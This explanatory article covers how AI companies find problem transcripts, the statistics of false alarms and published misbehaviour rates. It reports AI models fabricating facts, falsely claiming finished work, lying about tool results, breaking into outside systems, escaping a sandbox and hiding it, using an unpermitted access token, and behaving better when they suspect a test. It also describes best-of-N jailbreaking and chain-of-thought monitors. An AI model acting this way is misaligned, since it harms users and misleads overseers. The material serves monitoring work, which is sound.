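# How to find and review unusual AI conversations at scale

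## What transcript review does, and why rare problems bring many false alarms

Transcript review means finding the few conversations with an AI system that call for someone to act. Companies that run AI assistants and agents store a record, called a transcript, of each conversation or agent session, including any calls the model made to outside tools such as a web browser. Most transcripts contain ordinary coding, writing and research. A few contain a safety signal, meaning evidence of serious misuse, of a user in danger or of the model misbehaving.

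Nobody can find those few by reading everything. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that the AI company Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. The paper notes that users send millions of messages a day, far more than a human team could analyse, and that reading them is repetitive and sometimes distressing. So software goes through the transcripts first, and people read the ones it flags. Computer security teams have worked this way for decades, and they have long known that when the thing they are looking for is rare, most alarms are false, even if the detector is good.

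### The path of a transcript

Transcript review starts with logging, because some attacks show only across many requests, and a company that scans each message on arrival and then discards it can miss them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy in force since June 2026, gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. For its most capable models, Anthropic therefore began to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for business customers who had arranged for no storage. Many of those customers objected, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans them, and the customer's staff read whatever it flags.

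A gap in logging can make every later step of review fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. On the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models, a setting meant only for internal use stopped the filters from blocking and turned off the logging of flagged traffic. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there. The raw transcripts still existed, but there were no flags to show which ones were worth reading.

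Next, the transcript is scored automatically, often by a classifier, which is a model that scores a transcript for one predefined kind of problem. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves Claude models, with several running at once during the conversation, each for a different harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses a wider mix of tools. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. When a score is high enough, the software attaches a flag, an automatic mark saying that the transcript may contain a safety signal. At this point, before any person is involved, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply, or stop the reply altogether. Transcripts also reach reviewers without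 a flag, because OpenAI also acts on reports from users and outsiders, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

Software can also group transcripts with similar summaries into clusters, so that a reviewer can look at one pattern instead of a thousand separate cases. Clustering can happen at different stages of a review. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) first used AI judges, which are language models that read a transcript and give a reasoned verdict or severity score, and then clustered the judges' findings. Tamkin and colleagues clustered random samples of conversations, whether or not they had been flagged.

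The remaining flagged transcripts go into the review queue, an ordered list of transcripts waiting for a person to read them. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older Anthropic statement, says that people review the queue to decide edge cases and to audit the automated systems.

At OpenAI, trained staff then review the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time, because an automated system may detect a worrying phrase but not the intent behind it. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation, or escalate it to someone who can investigate further or act on it. Action ranges from a warning to a ban, and in a small number of cases OpenAI notifies the police or a teenager's parents.

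### Three kinds of finding

The most familiar kind of problem is misuse, where a user tries to get help with a fraud, a cyberattack or an act of violence. The company usually responds by restricting or closing the account.

A user in danger, such as someone who writes about suicide, may have broken no rule, and closing their account wouldn't help them. OpenAI says the model offers local crisis resources and encourages the person to turn to professionals or people they trust. It also says that parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may get a notice if reviewers see signs of acute distress.

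The third kind is misbehaviour by the model, where the user may have done nothing wrong and the AI system needs fixing. In a small example from Sheahan, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but the wording left it unclear whether to delete certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT did not ask which the user meant and supplied code that deleted entire rows, with no backup. The user came back to report that all the data had gone. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers a more serious case, in which there was no abusive customer to ban. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia while working through an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

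A transcript can fit more than one category. Sheahan's judges looked for model misbehaviour by searching for users whose mood got worse during a conversation. They picked out one transcript in which the user seemed distressed, but the distress was in a message the user wanted rewritten. The message pleaded with another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The assistant had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but it polished the plea anyway. Sheahan counts the case as human misuse if the user meant to mislead, and calls it fortunate that the judges caught it. Sorting transcripts strictly by the reason they were flagged would have sent this one to the wrong reviewer.

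### Why odd does not mean unsafe

Transcript review has to judge how dangerous a conversation is separately from how strange it is. Danger depends on what could happen as a result of the conversation, while strangeness depends only on how rare it is, so a strange conversation can be harmless and a dangerous one can be common.

Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Such text is dense with weapons, attacks and damage figures, looks like very little else that people type into an assistant, and is harmless. (The classifiers also stumbled over some perfectly mundane material. They flagged people asking for help with their résumés, possibly because a résumé is full of the personal details that turn up when someone is tracking a victim.)

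In the opposite case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Marketing staff routinely make such requests, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. The accounts stood out only because the cluster was so large. Investigators found that they were a coordinated network abusing the service, and Anthropic removed it.

In the keyword case, the problem lay in the accounts acting together, so a reviewer who judged each transcript separately would have counted no problems. A team that reports how common a problem is needs to specify whether it is counting transcripts, messages, users or groups of accounts.

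### Four rates and one formula

Four rates, each counted in transcripts, describe how well flagging works for a given problem. The base rate, p, is the share of all transcripts that contain the problem. Recall, r, is the share of transcripts with the problem that get flagged. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of transcripts without the problem that get flagged. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain the problem.

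People easily confuse the last two. A false-positive rate of 1% means that 1% of harmless transcripts are flagged, not that 1% of flags are wrong. If nearly all transcripts are harmless, that 1% can be a very large number of false alarms.

The rates fit together as follows. Out of N transcripts, Np contain the problem, and the software flags Npr of them. The other N(1 − p) are harmless, and the software flags N(1 − p)f of those. Precision is the first group of flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

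precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 contains a real problem, though measured base rates differ widely between problems. That makes 1,000 problem conversations a day and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 900 of the problem conversations and 99,990 of the harmless ones. Its precision would be 900 out of 100,890, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would open about 112 flagged transcripts for each real problem.

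Cutting the false-positive rate changes the picture much more than raising recall does:

| Recall | False-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 99,990 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

Perfect recall would barely raise precision. Cutting false positives tenfold raises it about ninefold, to roughly 8%, but eleven out of twelve flags are still false. The table is optimistic because it holds recall at 90% while false positives fall. A team that only raises the score needed for a flag will also miss some real cases. Reducing false positives without that loss takes a better classifier or a second, more careful filter after the first.

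A randomly chosen transcript has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the problem. A flag raises that chance to about 1 in 112, which is roughly ninety times higher but still too low for anyone to treat a flag as a finding.

Overall accuracy, the share of transcripts the software sorts correctly, doesn't show any of this. The classifier in the first row is right about 99% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time and would catch nobody.

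### Axelsson's argument from intrusion detection

The reasoning comes from Bayes' theorem, and ignoring p when judging an alarm is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a 2000 journal article by Stefan Axelsson, applied this reasoning to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. An earlier version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), already contained the core of the argument.

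Axelsson opens with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then considers a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records show signs of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall from 66% to 58%. If it still caught every intrusion but its false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%. Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system far more than the ability to recognise attacks.

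Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. Some systems that looked for known attack patterns came near it. Systems built on anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual as suspect, mostly did not, and their false-positive rates were at least ten times too high. The Dungeons & Dragons example illustrates the same problem. However, anomaly detection promised to catch attacks that nobody had described in advance, and pattern-matching systems did much worse on new attacks than on known ones. A classifier's recall on known examples may likewise overstate how well it catches new kinds of cases.

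The arithmetic is sound, but Axelsson said the inputs were guesses. Nobody had good figures for how often intrusions happened, and the model treated all intrusions alike, although some are much harder to detect than others. The same caution applies to AI transcripts. A service has a separate base rate for each kind of problem, so a false-positive rate that is tolerable for a common kind of fraud can be far too high for something a thousand times rarer.

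The argument also doesn't justify ignoring alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later study of the same problem, points out that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

A recent search at Anthropic followed the same pattern on a very large scale. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. To check for further cases, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from testing, training and related internal work. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged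 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of them. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents, which spanned seven test runs, and no others of similar or worse severity.

Seven runs among 9.2 million flags is about one in 1.3 million. Most of those flags were correct in a narrow sense, since a web address in a transcript is a possible sign of internet access, but they didn't point to what Anthropic wanted to find. A broad first stage has to accept many flags like these. The figures don't give a base rate for customer conversations, because these were internal transcripts, and the incidents happened in tests that told the model to attack something and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products.

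An earlier search had missed the fourth incident. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but it failed to collect a set of transcripts that belonged in the scan. As a result, a break-in from January went undiscovered until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A lower threshold in the July scan would not have helped, because the scan did not include the transcript of the break-in.

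## How often real safety problems appear in conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rates of serious problems in conversations with their own AI products, and most fall between a few in 100,000 and a few in 1,000. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that means anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of cases a day, which is too wide a range for planning a review team. Much of the spread comes from how the companies counted. Some rates are per user, others per conversation or per reply, and nearly all rely on automated detectors that make mistakes.

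### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that, of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. One person can show more than one kind of sign, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once.

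ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so even 0.07% of them is 560,000 people. The Decoder, a technology news site, published that figure, along with 1.2 million people a week for each of the other two categories. These figures are based on possible signs of a problem in people's messages, not on diagnoses.

OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of sensitive conversation looks like, having outside mental health experts review the definitions, and searching its traffic for matching conversations. More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project, mostly by writing or rating model responses. When several clinicians judged the same response, they agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Those ratings concern the quality of ChatGPT's replies, so they don't check the counts of users. OpenAI gave no sample size, sampling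 dates or false-positive rate for the counts. It called them an initial analysis and warned that, because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) again calls such cases rare but gives no new rates. It describes a kind of case that is easy to undercount. A user may show subtle signs of harmful intent in one conversation and make an ordinary-looking request in another, and only someone who sees both would worry. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about earlier safety-relevant conversations so that ChatGPT can take them into account. It keeps these notes for a limited time.

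### Why the same problem has several rates

OpenAI also estimated rates per message, which are much lower than the rates per weekly user. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, one-seventh of the user rate. Signs of emotional attachment appeared in 0.03%, one-fifth of the user rate.

Both rates can be right. Let u be the share of users affected in a week, m the average number of messages that a user sends in that week, and k the average number of messages in which an affected user shows the problem. Then

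share of messages = u × k / m

For psychosis or mania, u is 0.07% and the share of messages is 0.01%, so k/m is one-seventh. Suppose the average user sends 35 messages a week (OpenAI did not publish the real number). An affected user would then send five messages a week with signs of psychosis or mania, along with an unknown number of other messages. The two rates would be equal if affected users sent 35 such messages a week.

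This calculation doesn't work for suicide because OpenAI used different definitions for users and messages. Its user figure covers explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Its message figure, 0.05%, also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The message rate is a third of the user rate, but the difference in definitions affects that gap by an unknown amount.

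A rate per user also depends on the length of the period. OpenAI's weekly figure for signs of psychosis or mania, 0.07% of users, is compatible with very different yearly rates. The yearly rate is also 0.07% if the same people show signs every week, but about 3.6%, or 52 times higher, if they are different people each week and the user base stays the same size.

The share of conversations with a bad reply can likewise differ from the share of replies that are bad. Suppose every conversation has ten replies and 1 reply in 1,000 is bad. About 1% of conversations contain a bad reply if none has more than one, but only 0.1% do if every reply in an affected conversation is bad. A team therefore can't use the rate per reply alone to work out how many transcripts its reviewers will have to open.

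### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic's largest published count, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), counts problems per conversation. It covers 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads people to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether the conversation could plausibly have had that effect.

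Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first removed conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work, and those where the user showed malicious intent. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was reality distortion potential, where the assistant confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information. Severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations.

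At those rates, 10 million daily conversations would include about 7,600 with severe reality distortion potential and 33,000 with a severely vulnerable user. The second number is a poor measure of reviewers' workload, because vulnerability describes the user's situation, and the assistant may have handled the conversation well.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, and actions that users appeared to regret or that otherwise went against their values in 0.018%. The researchers treat these as probable lower bounds, since someone who regrets following the assistant's advice may never return to say so. Dividing 0.048% by 0.076% does not give the share of severe cases that led to harm, because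 the researchers looked for actual harm in both moderate and severe cases, and the 0.076% excludes moderate ones.

Rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all traffic. So a companionship app and a coding assistant built on the same model would have very different base rates, and Claude.ai's average shouldn't be assumed to apply to either.

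The human check on these ratings was stronger than anything OpenAI published with its October figures, but still loose for this purpose. Over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one severity level of a person's rating, but this counts as agreement even when the model rates a conversation "severe" and the person rates it "moderate". If there are five moderate conversations for every one that the model rates severe, and the model overrates one in ten of the moderate ones as severe, those will make up half of its severe cases. The screening step caused an error in the other direction, because it missed a little over 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any scale.

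Reviewers who rely on user complaints to find problems may miss some of them. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of such conversations in this set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but one possibility is that different kinds of users were leaving feedback.

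### Misbehaviour in ChatGPT's replies

OpenAI has also measured how often its models deceive users, and it reports many of these rates in system cards, the documents AI companies publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. According to a summary of the 2025 GPT-5 card by AEI, a think tank, the older o3 model reasoned deceptively in 4.8% of responses and GPT-5-thinking in 2.1%. These figures come from a monitor that read the model's chain of thought, the working notes a reasoning model writes before it answers. The monitor had 81% precision and 84% recall.

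OpenAI has since split deception into narrower categories. In the June 2026 paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, they used roughly 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation.

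The most common problem was fabricated facts. In 322 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 presented something as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise. The next most common problems were falsely claiming to have finished work (259 per 100,000), concealing uncertainty (247) and lying about tool results (207). Problems that most people would call dangerous were far rarer. The model reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 replies per 100,000 and gave unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide in 3.7.

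The sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. People who want help with a crime may well prefer Temporary Chats, which would make the measured rates of misuse too low.

Comparing these rates with the October 2025 ones is also risky, even when the labels match. In October, OpenAI found signs of emotional attachment in about 30 of every 100,000 messages. In March, Williams and colleagues found that the model encouraged unhealthy dependence in 32 of every 100,000 replies. The two detectors probably used different thresholds, on different models and different traffic. If the rates were comparable, they would suggest that ChatGPT responded badly to practically every attached user, but OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of conversations in a deliberately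 difficult test of the same problem.

Base rates also change over time. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000. For many categories, the rate changed more from week to week under a single model than it did when OpenAI released the next one. Some of this weekly variation may have come from changes to the instructions OpenAI gives the model. A base rate may therefore be out of date within months of being measured.

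Many of the rates in system cards are forecasts made by deployment simulation. OpenAI takes the opening part of real conversations with an old model, has the new model write the next reply, and grades that reply. When Williams and colleagues compared such forecasts with the rates measured after release, most were within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many.

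Fabricated facts, the category with the highest rate, also has one of the least reliable detectors. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from transcripts was causing false positives in this category, presumably because a true statement can look invented once the detail behind it is gone. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI also warns that the judge for fabricated facts is known to have lower precision.

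### Overreach by coding agents

A misbehaving coding agent can delete files or use someone's password, so OpenAI grades these cases by severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Level 4 means behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. A second model imitated the responses of outside tools so that the agent couldn't do real damage. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) at level 3 or above, compared with 73 runs (0.135%) by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the flagged Astra runs, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing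 in the conversation explicitly permitted this.

Milder flags were common. Astra got a level 1 or 2 flag, for things like overstating its confidence, in 13.6% of tasks. AiNews reported that the most common kinds of misbehaviour each affected less than 1% of traffic when OpenAI monitored tens of millions of real coding sessions by its staff. Both figures may be accurate, since only the first combines many categories, and the monitors were probably different. An agent has no single misbehaviour rate until someone sets the severity level to count.

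OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card put the level-3 rate at 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, less than a tenth of the later figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that increase was real, because OpenAI saw more level-3 behaviour from Sol than from GPT-5.5 both in simulation and when it monitored its staff's actual use. But OpenAI also changed the monitor over this period and expanded its list of misbehaviours from 6 categories to 11, so nobody can say how much of the increase was real.

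These rates are very different from the failure rates in adversarial tests, which the same documents often report. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a planted decoy in 55.4% of runs on a set of extremely hard hacking problems. OpenAI picked the problems because they were likely to provoke cheating. The result shows what the model may do under pressure, so it can't serve as a base rate for ordinary work.

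*Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026), a blog post on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate below 0.001% for cases in which the model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment it was supposed to stay in) and hid what it had done. A detector would need an extremely low false-positive rate to measure anything that rare without a person checking each flag.

### The rates side by side

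The table converts the main figures to cases per 100,000 users, conversations or replies. The third column is essential because it shows which unit each figure uses, and the published data don't allow conversion between them.

| Problem | Source and period | Counted among | Per 100,000 | Published check on the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | OpenAI, October 2025 | weekly users | 70 | none for the counts |
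| Signs of psychosis or mania | same | messages | 10 | none for the counts |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | same | weekly users | 150 | none for the counts |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | same | messages | 50 | none for the counts |
| Signs of emotional reliance | same | weekly users | 150 | none for the counts |
| Signs of emotional reliance | same | messages | 30 | none for the counts |
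| Severe user vulnerability | Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | conversations | about 330 | over 95% of ratings within one level of a person's |
| Severe reality distortion potential | same | conversations | 76 | same |
| Actual reality distortion | same | conversations | 48 | probable lower bound |
| Deceptive reasoning, GPT-5-thinking | AEI, on the 2025 system card | responses | 2,100 | 81% precision, 84% recall |
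| Fabricated facts, GPT-5.4 | Williams and colleagues, March 2026 | replies | 322 | validated, but no false-positive rate |
| Lying about tools, GPT-5.4 | same | replies | 207 | same |
| Reinforcing delusional beliefs, GPT-5.4 | same | replies | 5.2 | same |
| Unsafe help with self-harm, GPT-5.4 | same | replies | 3.7 | same |
| Level-3 overreach, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September 2026 | simulated coding tasks | 135 | recall tested on an earlier version |
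| Level-3 overreach, GPT-6 Astra | same | simulated coding tasks | 63 | same |

### Could false alarms explain these rates?

When a company reports the share of transcripts its detector flagged, that share includes the false alarms. In the symbols of the earlier precision formula,

measured rate = pr + (1 − p)f

Suppose a detector with 90% recall flags 0.05% of transcripts. The true base rate still depends on the detector's false-positive rate. If that is 0.005%, the base rate is about 0.05%. If it is 0.04%, the base rate is only about 0.01%, and four in five flags are false.

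Suppose the developers tested this detector beforehand and found a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The detector then flagged only 0.05% of real transcripts, so its false-positive rate must have been lower on real traffic than in the test. The true base rate could still be zero, or it could be slightly above 0.05%. A measured rate below the detector's known false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence of the true base rate. Statistical methods can correct for detector error, but only after someone has measured the error on similar traffic.

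The 2025 figure for GPT-5-thinking is fairly reliable. If the monitor flagged 2.1% of responses and 81% of those flags were correct, then about 1.7% of all responses were correctly flagged and 0.4% were false alarms. But a false-positive rate of 0.4% would be too high to be useful for the narrower 2026 categories, because even the most common one, fabricated facts, was flagged in only 0.32% of responses. The newer graders must have a lower false-positive rate, but how much lower is not public.

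The rarest categories have few enough flagged replies to check by hand. A rate of 3.7 per 100,000 in a sample of about 700,000 replies is about 26 replies. One person could read them all in a morning and count how many really were unsafe, although that wouldn't reveal unsafe replies the grader missed.

OpenAI's October figures are harder to judge. If the detector wrongly flagged just 1 message in 10,000, that would account for the entire message rate for psychosis or mania. False alarms could inflate the user rates even more, because each user sends many messages and a single false alarm may be enough to count that person. If the average user sends 35 messages a week and the detector wrongly flags 1 message in 100,000, only a tenth of the flagged messages would be false alarms, but they would affect about 0.035% of users, half of the published 0.07%. On these assumptions, the number of people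 with real signs of psychosis or mania would be 280,000 a week instead of 560,000. OpenAI has not explained how it calculated user rates from flagged messages, so this example shows how large the error could be, and the true error may be smaller.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. The footnote uses the same example as Axelsson, a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Classifiers also miss real cases. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that when the company's filters fail to block something they should, the classifier has usually underestimated its severity. If the detector behind the October figures makes the same kind of mistake, the count misses some people in real danger.

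Claude's severe reality distortion rate is informative only if the false-positive rate is well below 76 in 100,000, and agreement to within one severity level can't establish that. The severe vulnerability rate is over four times higher, so the same false-positive rate would affect it less.

The coding figures are based on very few flags. Even with a perfect monitor, chance alone could have produced anywhere from about 24 to 48 flags for Astra instead of 34. The monitor also makes mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, an earlier version caught 97.6% of 21 real transcripts that people had labelled as level 3, but only 69% of 63 borderline ones, so the rate depends heavily on how borderline cases are classified. Every level 4 flag so far has been either a false positive or a response to an artificial test.

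The comparison between Astra and Sol is more reliable than either rate, because the same monitor judged both models on the same tasks. If 20 of the flags in each run were false, the real counts would be 14 for Astra and 53 for Sol. Astra would still be the better model, and the ratio between the two counts would be larger than in the published figures.

### Who can check the figures

Outsiders have had little data to work with. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, discussed the October figures soon after they appeared. She noted that within a day *The New York Times* had published an opinion article by Steven Adler, who had led safety-related research projects at OpenAI until late 2024. OpenAI's post compared the quality of the model's replies before and after an update, but it gave no earlier figures for how many users were in distress,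 so readers couldn't tell whether the problem was growing. OpenAI's update the following May reported better replies again but still didn't show whether distress was becoming more common. OpenAI had also cautioned that its future measurements might not be comparable with the old ones.

A different objection to the simulated coding tasks is that a model may behave better because it suspects a test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found much higher rates of this awareness in its own experiments. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those experiments were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

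To address this in the coding tasks, OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had expressed such a suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. This filter misses any suspicion a model doesn't express, and OpenAI's own tests found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI amended it to stress that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

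Outsiders can partly check a company's rates without its private logs by using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants shared their transcripts in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations, had newer models rewrite each conversation's last reply, and graded the results. The estimated rates differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers started from OpenAI's recent private data. An outside group could use this method to detect a rate that a company had understated tenfold, but would probably miss one reported at half its true value. The method also covers only the model's behaviour and can't show how many of today's users are in danger, because the people in WildChat wrote their messages years ago.

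## Sampling to measure how common problems are and how many are missed

A detector's flags can't show how many real cases it missed. To estimate that, people have to read some of the transcripts it didn't flag. A team that can read only a few thousand of 10 million transcripts has to generalize from those, and what it can conclude depends on how it chooses them.

### What each way of sampling can show

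In a simple random sample, every transcript has the same chance of selection, so the share of sampled transcripts with a problem is an unbiased estimate of the share in all transcripts. This works even for problems nobody had thought of, because the selection doesn't depend on any detector. But rare problems hardly ever turn up. In the running example, 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a real problem, so a random sample of 3,000 has about a 74% chance of containing none. Random sampling works much better for common behaviour, such as the mild overreach that OpenAI's monitor flagged in 13.6% of coding tasks.

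A random sample of transcripts overrepresents heavy users. Someone who has 50 conversations a week is 50 times as likely to appear in it as someone who has one. A team that wants a rate per user should pick users at random and then read their conversations.

Stratified sampling divides the transcripts into groups, by product or language for example, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose 2% of conversations are in Turkish and 1% of those contain a particular problem. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include about 60 in Turkish, and more likely than not, none of them would have the problem. A team that sampled 1,000 Turkish conversations would expect to find ten cases. But stratifying helps only with the groupings the team chose in advance. If the team stratified by language and the problem is concentrated among users of one plug-in, the sample is little better than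 a random one.

A team can also give transcripts with high detector scores a higher chance of selection. In the running example, 1,000 flagged transcripts contain about nine real cases, while 1,000 random ones contain 0.1 on average. This method requires the least reviewing to collect real cases and measure precision. However, it is poor at finding cases the detector doesn't recognise, because they have low scores and so are rarely selected.

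Finally, a team can sample in response to an event. After a launch, it might read 500 random conversations that used the new feature on its first day, which gives a rate only for that feature on that day. A user complaint can lead straight to a case that every detector missed. But complaints can't measure how common a problem is, because their number depends on how many people notice the problem and bother to report it. Sharma and colleagues found thumbs-up ratings on disempowering conversations, so users may not report a problem if they seem pleased with the conversation.

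No sampling design gives information about transcripts that were never in the pool, such as the set missing from Anthropic's July scan of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic noticed that set was missing only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator.

### Reweighting an uneven sample

If some transcripts had a better chance of selection than others, simply counting the problems in the sample gives the wrong rate. The remedy is to count each transcript as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A transcript with a 1 in 20 chance stands for 20 transcripts, itself and 19 others that nobody read. So

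estimated number of real cases = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over the real cases in the sample

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The table applies it to one day of the running example, in which the team reads 9,000 transcripts, most of them from the top of the score range. The numbers of real cases are invented for illustration.

| Detector score | Transcripts that day | Read | Chance of selection | Real cases found | Estimated real cases |
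|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold (flagged) | 100,890 | 1,000 | 1 in 101 | 9 | 908 |
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Everything else | 9,799,110 | 3,000 | 1 in 3,266 | 0 | 0 |

The raw count is 13 real cases in 9,000 transcripts, or 0.14%. The weighted total is 988 cases in 10 million, or about 0.01%, so the raw rate is almost 15 times too high.

The bottom row is the weak point of this estimate. If the team had found one real case there, it would have counted as 3,266 cases and more than quadrupled the total. An estimate like this can be unbiased over many repetitions and still be far off in any one of them. If the team had read nothing from the bottom row, weighting could not have corrected for the omission, because a transcript with no chance of selection can't have a weight.

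For the same reason, the team should record each transcript's chance of selection when it draws the sample. Cases that came in through complaints have no known chance of selection, so the team should exclude them from the calculation, however serious they are.

### Correcting a detector's count for its errors

Another approach lets the detector score every transcript and then corrects the total for its errors. The earlier formula gave the measured rate as pr + (1 − p)f, where p is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. Solving it for p gives

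true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the result to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The top of the fraction removes the false alarms, and the bottom corrects for the missed cases. Both r and f have to come from a calibration set of transcripts that people have labelled.

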